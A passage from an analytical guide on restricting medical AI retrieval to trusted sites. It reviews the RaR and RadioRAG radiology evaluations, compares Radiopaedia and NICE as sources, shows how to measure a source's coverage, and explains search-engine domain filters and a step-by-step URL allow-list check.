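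Without retrieval, 17 of the models did significantly better than the unaided radiologist. But radiologists normally look at images, and these questions only described them, so the radiologist's aided score is more informative. When the radiologist had the same reports as the models, only GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better.

A language model had written the reports the radiologist read, so Wind and colleagues go too far when they present this as evidence that the retrieved material is useful even without a language model to synthesise it. The radiologist also always answered unaided first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each question a second time. Still, 18 more correct answers is a large gain, and the radiologist could judge the evidence instead of just following it.

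### What the relevance figures mean

The same radiologist judged whether each report was relevant to its question and failed any report that contained any incorrect or off-topic content. Only 48 of the 104 reports (46%) passed.

Wind and colleagues report that average accuracy on those 48 questions rose from 68% without retrieval to 81% with RaR. They don't give the matching figures for the other 56, but their tables contain enough data to calculate them. With RaR, the 25 models gave 1,942 correct answers out of 2,600, and 964 of these were on the 48 questions with relevant reports. That leaves 978 correct out of 1,400 on the other questions, or 70%. The same subtraction for the models without retrieval gives 66%.

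| Questions | Number | No retrieval | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report judged relevant | 48 | 68% | 81% |
| Report not judged relevant | 56 | 66% | 70% |
| All | 104 | 67% | 75% |

Nearly three-quarters of the net gain came from the 48 questions with relevant reports. Without retrieval, the models found the two groups of questions about equally hard, so the difference in gain probably comes from the reports. This is the best evidence in either study that finding the right material matters, and it suggests that a source with better coverage, or a better search of the same source, would raise the average.

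A report could fail the relevance rule and still help, which may explain the small gain on the other 56 questions. In one case about a clot in the lungs, the report discussed strain on the right side of the heart, which is directly relevant to the diagnosis, but also included unrelated descriptions of the heart. A reader could easily use the relevant part and ignore the rest.

In other cases the models did not need the report to answer correctly. One question describes very bright spots in the lung arteries of a patient who had undergone vertebroplasty, a procedure in which doctors inject cement into the spine. All 25 models correctly answered that cement had travelled to the lungs, although the radiologist had judged the report irrelevant. Half of the correct answers under RaR came with a report that failed the rule. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are harder to audit.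 This is a serious weakness in a system whose selling point is that clinicians can check its sources.

#### The hallucination rate

Wind and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had a relevant report, though the word more often means that a model has made something up. They give an average rate of about 9%, but this is a share of all 104 questions, including 56 for which the models had no relevant report and so could not hallucinate under this definition. On the other 48 questions, the models had a relevant report and still gave 236 wrong answers out of 1,200, or 20%.

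The best models did far better than that. By the same count, o3 was wrong on 2 of the 48 questions and GPT-5 on 3, while the tiny Qwen 2.5-0.5B was wrong on 27. Every model missed a question about a boy with scoliosis, which accounts for 25 of the 236 errors. The answer key may be wrong on that question, because the models' diagnosis matches the title of the original case.

A more typical failure involved a two-year-old with a large lung mass. Most models relied on biopsy findings that suggested a muscle tumour. They did not account for the child's age and the imaging, which pointed to pleuropulmonary blastoma, a rare childhood cancer. The radiologist combined these details and answered correctly.

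The choice of denominator also affects the comparison between the two tests. Wind and colleagues describe the hallucination rates as nearly identical, at 9.2% in both. But the Munich test had relevant reports for 48 of 65 questions, a much larger share than in the main test. Among those 48, the hallucination rate was 12%, compared with 20% in the main test. On the 17 Munich questions without a relevant report, the models were right 89% of the time, slightly more often than on the other 48. Relevance seems to have mattered little there, probably because most models could answer the questions without help.

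#### Why RadioRAG's relevance figure is not comparable

RadioRAG's search found relevant material for 72% of the RSNA questions and 83% of the 24 new ones, while the figure for the newer system, RaR, was 46% across both sets. These figures don't show which system searches better, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues judged RaR by a different rule and on different material. They asked whether RaR's articles and passages were fully relevant to the question. RadioRAG passes on three passages, while RaR writes a report on four diagnoses, three of them wrong, so RaR has many more chances to include something off-topic.

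Both figures also depend on very few people's judgement. In the RaR study, one radiologist assigned all the relevance labels without a second reader, so we don't know how far another expert would agree. As written, the description of that radiologist's role is also contradictory. Wind and colleagues write that the radiologist reviewed every model's answer for correctness, but also that the radiologist had no access to the models' answers or the answer key before the paper was submitted. The 46% is best read as a rough figure for how often RaR produced a clean report, not as Radiopaedia's coverage.

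### The cost in time

With GPT-4, RadioRAG took about 115 seconds per question, compared with 30 seconds for the model by itself. Extracting the key phrases took roughly 10 seconds, searching Radiopaedia 30, preparing the articles 40 and writing the answer 35.

RaR took an average of 324 seconds per question, compared with 54 seconds without retrieval. On the Munich questions, the average rose from 35 to 168 seconds. Wind and colleagues replaced unusually long times with the average of the others before calculating these figures, so a user would sometimes wait much longer than the averages suggest.

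Research and report writing take about 100 seconds per question in the main test. The rest of the delay comes from the model under test, which has to process a long report before it answers. This adds almost nothing for small models. Llama3-Med42-8B went from 1.4 seconds to 108, and nearly all of the increase came from research. Qwen 3-235B went from 98 seconds to 1,703, more than 28 minutes per question, and answered only one more of the 104 questions correctly.

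Wind and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for non-emergency cases but doubt that it is for urgent work. They suggest running parts of the research in parallel, or starting it only when the model has low confidence in its answer. The second idea would save the most time with strong models, but it works only if the model's confidence is low when its answer is wrong. In the case of the two-year-old, a model with high confidence in a diagnosis of muscle tumour would never have started the search.

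### The missing open-web comparison

Neither study let the models search the open web. The eight-point gain from RaR is the difference between models given reports based on Radiopaedia and models given no retrieved text, so it doesn't show how the models would have scored with the same research process and no site restriction. They might have done worse because of unreliable pages, or better because a wider search could have filled some of the gaps behind the 56 reports that failed the relevance rule.

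The neurology study also found a gain of about eight points in its two stronger models, but it compared restricted search with open search. The similar numbers are a coincidence, and the radiology result does not confirm the neurology result.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues proposed comparing RadioRAG with models that search the web, such as Perplexity's. Testing RaR on the open web would need only a small software change, which is to remove the Radiopaedia restriction from the queries and the check on the results. The same questions could then be run again, but they would be a harder problem than the software. Eighty of them come from RSNA cases that are online with their diagnoses, so an open search could find the original case and copy the answer. A fair comparison would have to block those pages or use unpublished cases.

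## Choosing the permitted source and measuring what it covers

Wind and colleagues chose Radiopaedia because it is peer reviewed and open access, and because they could get permission to use it. A builder in another specialty or country has to choose from a longer list of candidates. It makes sense to check first who edits and reviews a site, then its scope, how often its text changes, which country it serves, whether its licence allows automated use, and whether its addresses stay the same. Starting with editing and review avoids negotiating a licence for a site whose articles nobody checks.

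Radiopaedia and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, give very different answers to these questions.

### Who reviews the text

Radiopaedia is an open-edit site, written mostly by radiologists and trainees, that likens its ideals to Wikipedia's. According to its *Editorial team* page, editors have to review every edit, and there are hundreds a day. An editor gives each set of changes an up vote, a neutral approval or a down vote, mainly for style and general quality. Unlike journal peer review, this doesn't always happen before the public can read the text. New articles and cases from relatively new users stay offline until an editor has looked at them. But an article stays public even if an editor votes an edit down, and the editor can then correct the text or contact the contributor. A live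 search could therefore return a sentence that an editor has marked as poor, or one that no editor has read yet.

The wait for review is usually short. Of the 50 edits listed in one snapshot of Radiopaedia's *Recently changed content* page, 46 had a reviewer within about three days, and a new article on cytokine release syndrome had one after about six. The other three had no reviewer, and all were edits to cases, which are individual patients' scans with a description. A case belongs to the user who uploaded it, and editors hold it to a looser standard than an article. A cautious builder could permit only the site's articles.

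Radiopaedia also has a board of outside specialists, but according to its *Expert Advisers* page, they haven't reviewed all of the content and won't review every edit. Under the site's *Terms of Use*, the company does not guarantee accuracy, because users submit the content.

A NICE committee agrees the recommendations before publication. According to NICE's *Decision-making committees*, all members are independent of NICE, and some are lay members who speak for patients and carers. NICE also releases drafts for consultation, which can change before formal publication, so a system that permits the whole NICE website needs a way to tell drafts from final guidance.

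### What the site sets out to cover

Radiopaedia aims to have one article on every topic relevant to radiology. Articles also discuss treatment, but Radiopaedia tells contributors that radiologists need this information mainly to recognise how scans look afterwards. The site is therefore well suited to questions about how a tumour appears on MRI, but probably not to questions about the dose of a drug for that tumour.

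NICE's web domain also carries other organisations' work, which makes NICE's own scope easy to overestimate. NICE supplies its content to software developers through an API, which lets one program request data from another. The API includes all published guidance but not the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British drug reference, or the Clinical Knowledge Summaries, which general practitioners use for everyday problems. A general practice assistant built on the API alone would lack the two sources its users probably consult most.

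### How the text ages

Radiopaedia has no fixed timetable for checking old articles. Its *Existing article review process* describes periodic reviews, either ad hoc or as part of a project, in which editors should look for relevant papers from the last two to five years. They should also check the references, which have built up over many years and sometimes come from inappropriate sources. A recent "last revised" date may therefore mean only that someone made a minor edit, such as correcting punctuation.

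NICE monitors its guidance more formally. It looks for information that contradicts, reinforces or clarifies its recommendations, and may then update, amend or retire them (NICE, 2025). Because NICE can't monitor every topic equally closely, *Maintaining and updating our guideline portfolio* gives priority to national health priorities, fast-moving or uncertain evidence, large costs and health inequalities. Guidance on topics outside these priorities may wait much longer for an update.

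An analysis from the early 2010s found that 14% of NICE's clinical guidelines needed a substantial update three years after publication, and about half did after five. NICE has changed its process since then, so these figures are only a rough guide. But clinicians find it hard to put guidance into practice if it keeps changing, according to NICE's *Interim clinical guideline surveillance process and methods guide 2013* (2013).

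### Which country's medicine

Suppose a 45-year-old woman asks whether she is due for a mammogram. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends one every two years from the age of 40. The NHS in England starts inviting women at about 50, every three years. A system that doesn't know where she lives can cite either source accurately and still give her advice meant for a different country.

The country a source is written for matters less for some kinds of content. Radiopaedia's descriptions of scans are useful across countries because a collapsed lung looks the same on an X-ray in Leeds and in Denver. Its advice on follow-up imaging may not be, since contributors can draw on recommendations from professional organisations in different countries.

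### Permission to use the pages

A website that is free to read may still restrict automated use. Radiopaedia's *Creative Commons Licence* page allows people to copy and adapt its content if they credit it, share the result under the same licence and do not use it commercially, directly or indirectly. The terms also prohibit using the site as an imaging data set in AI research or downloading it in bulk with automated scripts, and Radiopaedia reserves the right to block unauthorised automated access. Radiopaedia's community director, Drjermy, complained on the AI platform Hugging Face about a data set that someone had scraped without permission (*Copyright infringement*).

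These clauses mostly cover copying many cases, and it is less clear how they apply to software that reads a few articles to answer one question. The obvious solution is to ask permission first, as Wind and colleagues did. A company that wants to sell such a system should assume it needs its own agreement.

NICE's open content licence covers use in the UK only and excludes use with AI. Anyone who wants to use AI on the content needs NICE's written permission and a signed licence, with a fee for international use. Permission for the BNF and the Clinical Knowledge Summaries has to come from their own copyright owners. A product that relies on a site-restricted query for `nice.org.uk` could therefore break NICE's terms, and a rule that also admits subdomains would bring in the BNF at `bnf.nice.org.uk`. The open licence does not affect existing legal exceptions such as fair dealing, but a lawyer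 would need to assess whether one of them covers a given system.

The open licence also forbids rewording individual recommendations. If an AI licence carried the same condition, the system would have to quote each recommendation exactly. Quoting is also safer, because models often drop qualifiers when they paraphrase.

Terms can change after a system is running, so a builder may need to check them more than once. In August 2025 the medical journal Cureus (2025) announced that AI companies must ask permission to use its articles, arguing that the companies had exploited ambiguity in open licences.

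### Addresses that keep working

A citation is useful only if the clinician can open it later and find the same text. *Radiopaedia identification number (rID)* (Gaillard, Murphy and Knipe) describes a unique number that identifies each article or case. Pages also have a permanent link and a revision history. The text at that link can change after the system reads it, so the system should store the revision date with the link.

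NICE's web addresses include a guideline number, which helps, but NICE doesn't guarantee to keep supplying the content. When NICE withdraws guidance, someone has to remove any copies from the system.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

RadioRAG and RaR each permit one site. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) sends each question to some of ten named sites. *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question—Answering* (Atri, Shin and Hartvigsen, 2025) favours websites whose addresses have certain endings. EvidenceGrade, a feature OpenEvidence launched in July 2026, grades sources instead of excluding weak ones.

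| Boundary | What it lets in | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| One site (Radiopaedia) | Everything on the site, including edits awaiting review | All other sources, however good |
| Routed list (Chen and colleagues) | Ten named sites, chosen by type of question | Most specialist societies and most journals' own sites |
| Endings `.gov` and `.edu` (Atri and colleagues) | Any page from a US government body or university | The World Health Organization (WHO), NICE, the NHS, Mayo Clinic and most medical societies |
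| Grades (EvidenceGrade) | Strong and weak studies, with a letter attached | Only what is missing from OpenEvidence's index |

#### A routed list

Chen and colleagues built their system to write rubrics, which are checklists for scoring a medical answer. It doesn't answer patients itself, but a system that did could choose sources in the same way. The prompt gives a language model four groups of sites:

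- For guidelines, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), WHO, NICE and the Merck Manuals.
- For drugs, Drugs.com and the BNF.
- For patient education, Mayo Clinic, Cleveland Clinic and the NHS.
- For research, PubMed.

The model infers what the user wants and writes three to five search queries, each combining medical terms with a suitable site. A question about a drug interaction should go to Drugs.com or the BNF, so that a long article on the disease is less likely to displace the answer.

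The list is much broader than a single site and still short enough for a person to vet. However, the groups are defined by web addresses, which can also admit material that doesn't fit the group. Chen and colleagues describe the PubMed category as peer-reviewed literature, but its filter is `site:ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, a domain that also holds textbooks and some preprints.

The finished rubrics covered 50.2% of the points in physicians' checklists, compared with 40.8% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without search. Removing the routing step made results worse on both an English and a Chinese question set. That step both rewrites the question and picks the sites, so the drop doesn't show how much the choice of sites contributed. Removing the step that works out what the user needs and what information is missing caused the largest loss.

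#### Whole endings

Atri and colleagues designed their system for people who are having weight-loss surgery. When its stored documents don't answer a question, it searches the web and scores each page *s* against the question *q*:

*R* = *I*(*s*) × BM25(*s*, *q*)

*I*(*s*) is 1 if the address ends in `.gov` or `.edu` and 0 otherwise. BM25 is a standard measure of relevance that increases with the number of shared words, especially rare ones. Because the two are multiplied, every page whose address ends differently scores zero, however relevant it is.

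This rule takes one line of code, and nobody has to vet any sites. But a domain ending only shows what type of organization registered the address, so it doesn't measure a page's quality. Only US government bodies can register a `.gov` address, and `.edu` is mostly for accredited American colleges and universities. A university may use its address for a surgeon's guide to recovery, a press release about a study in mice, and a student's essay, and all three would pass. Only two of Chen and colleagues' ten sites, the CDC's and PubMed's, would pass. Radiopaedia would fail, as would both neurology sites that improved answers in Masanneck and colleagues' test.

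Outside the United States the rule makes little sense. A British hospital that adopted it would exclude its own health service.

#### Grades instead of exclusion

EvidenceGrade adapts GRADE, a method that Cochrane, WHO and many guideline groups use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. As Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reports, the software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and gives the answer a letter:

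- A means the best designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- B means suitable designs with notable limits, such as modest sample sizes.
- C means weaker support, such as expert opinion or narrative reviews.
- D means case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
- U means that the software could not assign a grade.

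The advantage of grading sources is clearest for rare conditions, where a case report may be the only evidence. A search limited to guidelines would then return nothing, while OpenEvidence can show the report with a grade of D. Pennic (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that formal reviews and guidelines cover only a small fraction of the questions that arise in practice.

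The weakness is that a program has to make a judgement on which experts differ. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* states that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Fierce Healthcare gives no figures on how often EvidenceGrade agrees with human raters. Giving an A to guidelines with strong recommendations is also a problem, because guideline groups sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for instance when the condition is life-threatening. Unlike excluding a page, grading it can keep clinicians from being misled only if they read the grade.

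A short list of named sites seems the best starting point for most clinical tools, because someone can check each site against the criteria above. Grades could then help the reader weigh the results. Domain endings are better for suggesting sites to add to the list than for replacing it.

### How a trusted source can still mislead

Cochrane's 2011 review of antibiotics is an example of an old page on a good site. Software can make this problem worse by saving copies. Atri and colleagues' system keeps a store of about 500 documents, and when it needs space it removes the one with the lowest value of

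0.6 × (how often users need it) + 0.4 × (a score that falls with time since last use)

Neither part depends on whether the medical content is still current. A popular page can therefore stay in the store after its publisher has corrected or withdrawn the original. A safer design would also refetch each page on a schedule.

Retracted studies can persist in a similar way. PubMed labels retracted papers, but software that cuts an abstract into passages may lose the label, and a review that relied on the paper usually has no label. In a 2013 JAMA paper, Zarychanski and colleagues pooled trials of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave to critically ill patients. With every trial included, the increase in deaths was borderline. When they left out seven trials by a researcher with retractions for misconduct, the risk of death was clearly higher with the fluid, by about 9%. A system that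 retrieved an older review could still give the more reassuring answer. Builders can check cited papers against the Retraction Watch database, but this won't catch reviews that relied on retracted papers.

Disclosures of conflicts of interest are also easily lost before text reaches the model. Radiopaedia requires contributors to disclose financial relationships from the previous 24 months and shows the disclosures on the page, but the passage the model receives will rarely include them. NICE usually keeps companies with a direct commercial interest off its committees, although it makes exceptions and the companies can still comment as stakeholders. How a source or tool is funded matters as well. Radiopaedia's terms allow commercial sponsorship, and OpenEvidence is free to doctors because it carries advertising, though the company told Fierce Healthcare in May that a version without advertising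 was on the way. None of this shows that money has changed an answer, but it is a reason to ask how a source is funded before adding it to a list.

Competent guideline groups disagree, as they do about mammograms at 45. A system with one permitted source hides the disagreement, so its answer looks more settled than the field is. If several sources are permitted, the system may detect the disagreement. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to look for inconsistencies between sources and record them. They describe this step as resolving conflicts, but recording them is the better aim here, because the choice between two national guidelines depends on the patient's country, not on which text the model rates as more convincing.

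### What comparisons of collections have found

Researchers have tested different collections on the same questions, which can help in choosing one. The best-known early comparison, MedRAG (Xiong and colleagues, 2024), tested PubMed abstracts, StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia on 7,663 questions, mostly from exams and research papers. Combining all the collections worked best overall, and the most useful single collection depended on the type of question. The models tested are now very old, so the sizes of their gains are a poor guide to what current models would gain.

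Newer results are mixed. In most of Nourbakhsh and colleagues' tests, the choice between expert and lay collections made little difference, and retrieval helped most when the collection matched the questions. In the long COVID comparison, DiGiacomo and colleagues got their best answers from a small collection that combined guidelines with high-quality systematic reviews. That collection did better than a single guideline, which was too narrow, and better than a search of a huge literature database. However, another language model judged the answers, and the study covered only one disease.

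These results conflict on whether a bigger collection is better, but in all of them the match between the collection and the questions matters. That match depends on who will use the system, so nobody can look it up in a paper.

### Measuring coverage before building

Measuring coverage takes fairly little work and no software. The builders collect a random sample of questions from the people who will use the system, and clinicians search the candidate site for each answer.

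The test questions have to be ones that patients or clinicians have really asked. Atri and colleagues' set of 1,302 questions includes 611 from PubMedQA, a collection that turns research papers into questions, and experts flagged 201 of those as unlike patients' everyday concerns. One is whether a hormone changes the fatty acids in different deposits of body fat. PubMed would score almost perfectly on such questions because they came from PubMed, and the result would not show whether it covers a patient's question about when she can drive again. Better sources are calls to a hospital's advice line, requests to its medical library, or questions that doctors write in a notebook over a fortnight, with patients' details removed.

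Clinicians also need a firm rule for what counts as an answer. A reasonable standard is that a colleague could act on the page without looking elsewhere, and that the advice is current and applies in the right country. A page that only mentions the disease would not qualify. In the audit of MAM-AI, a stricter rule lowered the coverage figure by seven points. Two clinicians should mark each question separately, then discuss any disagreements. They should browse the site as well as search it, so that they don't mistake a poor search function for missing content.

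Suppose the site answers 72 of 100 questions. Another sample would give a slightly different number, so the builders need a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. With *p* as the share covered, *n* as the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a site covers 72 of 100 sampled questions, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage is about 63% to 80%. If it covers 288 of 400, the share is the same, but the interval narrows to between 67% and 76%. A hundred questions are enough to reject a site that covers a third of what users ask, but too few to choose between a site that covers 70% and one that covers 75%.

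The average can hide a serious gap, so the result needs breaking down by type of question. These made-up figures for a radiology site also add up to 72:

| Type of question | Asked | Covered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a finding looks like or suggests | 50 | 45 (90%) | 79% to 96% |
| Which scan to do next, and when | 20 | 15 (75%) | 53% to 89% |
| Treatment | 20 | 9 (45%) | 26% to 66% |
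| Local procedures and costs | 10 | 3 (30%) | 11% to 60% |

This site would suit a tool for interpreting scans but would be a poor basis for one that advises on treatment. The bottom row has too few questions to conclude much from. Rare types need extra questions. In Atri and colleagues' set, only 5% of questions concern cost and insurance, so a random hundred would include about five. If the builders add more, they should weight each type by its real share of questions when they calculate the overall figure.

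The uncovered questions are also worth reviewing. Some will have no published answer, such as which scanner is free on Thursday, so adding sites won't help with them. For the rest, clinicians can note which other site has the answer. Choosing the site that answers the most of these remaining questions often gives a different result from choosing the one that covers the most questions overall. Suppose the first site misses 28 of 100 questions. A general radiology reference covers 75 of the 100 but only 4 of those 28, while a drug reference covers just 15 of the 100 but 12 of the 28. Adding the general reference would raise coverage from 72% to 76%, and adding the drug reference would raise it to 84%.

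## Restricting the search and checking the address of every result

RaR limits its searches to Radiopaedia in two ways. The search tool adds `site:radiopaedia.org` to every query, then tests whether each result's address belongs to Radiopaedia. One measure alone would not be enough because they serve different purposes.

Suppose a search of the whole web for "left atrial mass, low signal on MRI" returns ten results, only one of them from Radiopaedia. A system with just the domain check would discard the other nine and answer from that one. With the site operator, all ten results can come from Radiopaedia. But the operator is only a request to a search engine that someone else runs. If the engine ignored or misapplied it, a system without a domain check could pass ten pages from unknown sites to the model without warning anyone.

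Checking an address against a permitted domain also takes far less than a millisecond. Wind and colleagues don't report how many results their check rejected, so we can't tell how often the search operator alone would have let through a page from outside the permitted sites.

### How a site operator behaves

According to Google's help page, the `site:` operator accepts a domain, a full address or the beginning of an address. `site:example.com` covers every hostname under that domain, such as `www.example.com` and `recipes.example.com`. Using the beginning of an address can limit the search to one section of a site. Radiopaedia keeps its articles under `/articles/` and its cases under `/cases/`, so a builder who trusts only the articles could search with `site:https://radiopaedia.org/articles/`.

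Google warns that a `site:` search doesn't necessarily return every matching address in its index. A site owner quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google* had checked 180 pages one by one and found them all in the index, but saw only 28 in the search results. John Mueller of Google replied that a `site:` search is not a complete collection of a website's pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Posts On Search Operators Limitations Including Google's Retrieval Limits* (2021) quotes Google's explanation that operators are "bound by indexing and retrieval limits".

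These warnings are mainly for site owners who want to list all their pages. The gaps will usually matter less for a clinical query, which also contains medical words and needs only one or two good pages. Still, Google doesn't guarantee that any particular page will appear, so an empty result doesn't prove that Radiopaedia has no article on the subject. RaR's repeated attempts help when a query was poorly worded, but they can't find a page that is missing from the search engine's index. Missing pages also make the number of results an unreliable estimate of a site's coverage.

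A query also needs words besides the operator. Without them, Google doesn't rank the results, and their order is close to random, except that the shortest address tends to come first. If the step that reduces a question to keywords returned nothing and the software searched anyway, it would get an arbitrary set of Radiopaedia pages, all of which would pass the domain check. The software should not send a query that has no keywords.

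### Passing the operator through a metasearch program

RaR searches through its own copy of SearXNG, which forwards queries to other search engines. According to SearXNG's documentation, the search syntax that works depends on what each engine supports. An engine that doesn't recognise `site:radiopaedia.org` might treat it as ordinary text and favour pages that mention Radiopaedia, such as a blog post linking to one of its articles.

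Builders can choose which engines receive a query. In SearXNG's *Search syntax*, an exclamation mark before a name selects an engine, so `!ddg` sends the query to DuckDuckGo and `!wp` sends it to Wikipedia. A builder who has tested the site operator on one engine can therefore send queries only to that engine. There is a small risk that a stray `!wp` in a user's question will send the search to Wikipedia, so the software should remove such codes from the question before adding its own.

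Running SearXNG locally fixes its version, but the outside search engines it queries keep updating their indexes and rankings. The same query can therefore return different pages a month later, although Wind and colleagues write that running it locally ensures consistent and reproducible results. Anyone who wants to repeat a test exactly has to save the search results. Queries also still leave the hospital, because the outside engines receive the text.

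### Searching several sites

A builder with two permitted sites can join the `site:` operators with OR, as in `migraine prevention (site:aan.com OR site:neurology.org)`. Joining them with AND would find nothing, because no page is on both sites. Users of Haystack, an open-source toolkit for building retrieval systems, used to have to write these combinations by hand. Its developers came to consider this a workaround and added a setting called `allowed_domains` in version 1.20.

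Alternatively, the software can send a separate query for each site. In a combined search, one large site can take all ten places. Separate searches give each site its own ten and show which sites returned nothing, but they cost more. At the $10 per 1,000 searches listed in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, searching ten sites separately would cost 10 cents per question, plus the cost of processing the text. The separate lists also have no common ranking, so the software has to score passages from all the sites against the question.

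In RaR, ordinary code adds the operator to every query. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a language model writes the complete queries, including the sites, which then go to Tavily, a commercial search service. A model can omit the operator or misspell a domain. Builders can avoid this by having the model pick sites from a numbered list and having code turn its choice into the operator.

### Domain filters in commercial search tools

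Several companies offer a search tool with a setting for permitted domains, so builders don't have to write operators. Masanneck and colleagues used Perplexity's setting to limit searches to the two neurology sites. The limits of that setting in the table below come from TanStack, which makes open-source programming tools and offers a connector to Perplexity's search. The other two companies describe their own filters, and Anthropic's fullest description is in its *Server tools*.

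| | Perplexity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of entries | 20 | 100 | No number given, but a very long list can cause an error |
| Does an entry cover its subdomains? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Can an entry include a path? | Yes | Documentation mentions only domains | Yes for searching, no for fetching pages |
| Permitted and blocked lists together? | No | Described as alternatives | No |

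A list of 20 is enough for the ten sites in Chen and colleagues' prompt, but a general practice assistant that needed several societies for each specialty could easily exceed that limit. Perplexity's filter also accepts top-level domains, so a builder could permit everything under `.gov`. This would allow and block many of the same pages as Atri and colleagues' rule.

#### Subdomains

In Anthropic's filter, an entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com`, but an entry for `docs.example.com` doesn't cover the main site or its other subdomains. On the NICE website, the British National Formulary has its own subdomain, so a builder who allows `nice.org.uk` also allows the formulary. The builder can't block it separately, because a request can't contain both an allow list and a block list. A builder can exclude the formulary by allowing `www.nice.org.uk` instead.

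Naming a subdomain can also exclude too much. In OpenAI's documentation, the permitted list for an example question about semaglutide for diabetes contains `www.who.int`. The World Health Organization keeps many of its publications at `iris.who.int`, which is not a subdomain of `www.who.int`. A builder who copied the list would probably lose those publications without noticing. The example also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which is unnecessary because none of them is on the permitted list.

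#### Paths

Suppose a builder using Anthropic's tools wants only Radiopaedia's articles and permits `radiopaedia.org/articles`. The search tool accepts this entry and returns articles. But Anthropic's tool for fetching whole pages compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. If the builder gives both tools the same list, the model can find the articles but can't open them. Permitting all of `radiopaedia.org` in the fetching tool fixes this, but then the model can also open case pages, so the builder's own code has to check the path.

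#### Missing settings

A missing filter is more dangerous than one with a wrong entry. In OpenAI's interface for agents, no filter applies if the list of permitted sites is left out, so a system that loses this setting in an update will search the whole web without an error message. OpenAI says its older `web_search_preview` tool doesn't support filters. An incorrectly formatted entry is safer, at least with Anthropic, whose software rejects the whole request, but a correctly formatted entry for the wrong site will go through.

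### Checking before or after the model reads

RaR's search tool checks addresses before any text reaches a model. When a vendor runs the search, the builder's check usually comes after the model has read the results. Anthropic, for example, runs the searches and gives Claude the results during a single request, and the builder's code normally receives the addresses together with the finished answer. By then the model may already have used a page from an outside site, and the builder's check can only stop the answer from reaching a clinician.

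The check also needs every address the model consulted. OpenAI returns citations by default, but a model often reads more pages than it cites, so developers have to request a field called `sources` to get the full list. This field can also contain labels that aren't web addresses, such as `oai-weather` for a live data feed, and a clinical system should reject these too.

Anthropic offers a setting that can remove search results from the response when Claude has already filtered them with its own code. This shortens the response but also removes the addresses the builder needs to check.

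Such a check can find the kind of fault reported in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a forum post about blocked sites appearing among OpenAI's sources. The developer found 5, 13 and 65 cases in different test runs but didn't see the problem again in two or three later runs, and someone who replied couldn't reproduce it. Nobody in the discussion established the cause, though one suggestion was that the filter acted only after the pages had been retrieved. If a fault like this can come and go, a test before launch isn't enough, and the software has to check every answer.

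Builders who want to check pages before the model reads them can use a search service that returns results to their own code, as Tavily does for Chen and colleagues. The code discards results from outside the trusted sites and passes the rest to the model. This takes more programming, but it prevents other sites' pages from reaching the model.

Models may also answer without searching. Anthropic says Claude answers directly when a question draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. Many medical questions fit that description. A check that only looks for addresses to reject would then pass, because there are no addresses. The software should require at least one accepted page before it presents an answer as based on the permitted source.

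### The domain check, step by step

For a permitted domain such as `radiopaedia.org`, the check works like this:

1. Parse the address with a standard URL library, which splits it into its parts. Reject the address if this fails or if the scheme isn't `http` or `https`.
2. Take the hostname. Leave out the path, any username or port number, and anything after a question mark.
3. Put the hostname in lower case and remove a dot at the very end, if there is one.
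4. Accept the hostname if it equals the permitted domain or ends with a dot followed by the permitted domain. Otherwise reject it.
5. Fetch the page. If the server redirects to another address, repeat steps 1 to 4 on that address before following it. Test the final address before using the text.
6. Log every rejected address with the query, the time and the reason.

If there are several permitted domains, an address passes when it satisfies step 4 for any of them.

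The dot in step 4 is easy to forget. Without it, the test would accept `notradiopaedia.org`, which ends with the right letters but is a different domain that anyone could try to register.

The next table compares this check with three faulty tests. One accepts any address that contains "radiopaedia.org", another accepts any hostname that ends with it, and the last accepts any address that starts with "https://radiopaedia.org". None converts the text to lower case. Mistakes are in bold.

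| Address | Domain check | Address contains the name | Hostname ends with the name | Address starts with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://radiopaedia.org/articles/pneumothorax` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `https://www.radiopaedia.org/articles/pneumothorax` | Accept | Accept | Accept | **Reject** |
| `https://Radiopaedia.org/articles/pneumothorax` | Accept | **Reject** | **Reject** | **Reject** |
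| `https://radiopaedia.org.example.com/` | Reject | **Accept** | Reject | **Accept** |
| `https://notradiopaedia.org/` | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** | Reject |
| `https://example.com/?ref=radiopaedia.org` | Reject | **Accept** | Reject | Reject |
| `https://radiopaedia.org@example.com/` | Reject | **Accept** | Reject | **Accept** |
| `https://web.archive.org/web/2019/https://radiopaedia.org/articles/pneumothorax` | Reject | **Accept** | Reject | Reject |

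Checking whether the address contains the name is the worst of the three tests, because it accepts all five outside addresses. In `radiopaedia.org.example.com`, the registrable domain is `example.com`, and its owner can put any words in front of it. In the address with the @ sign, "radiopaedia.org" is a username, and the page is on `example.com`.

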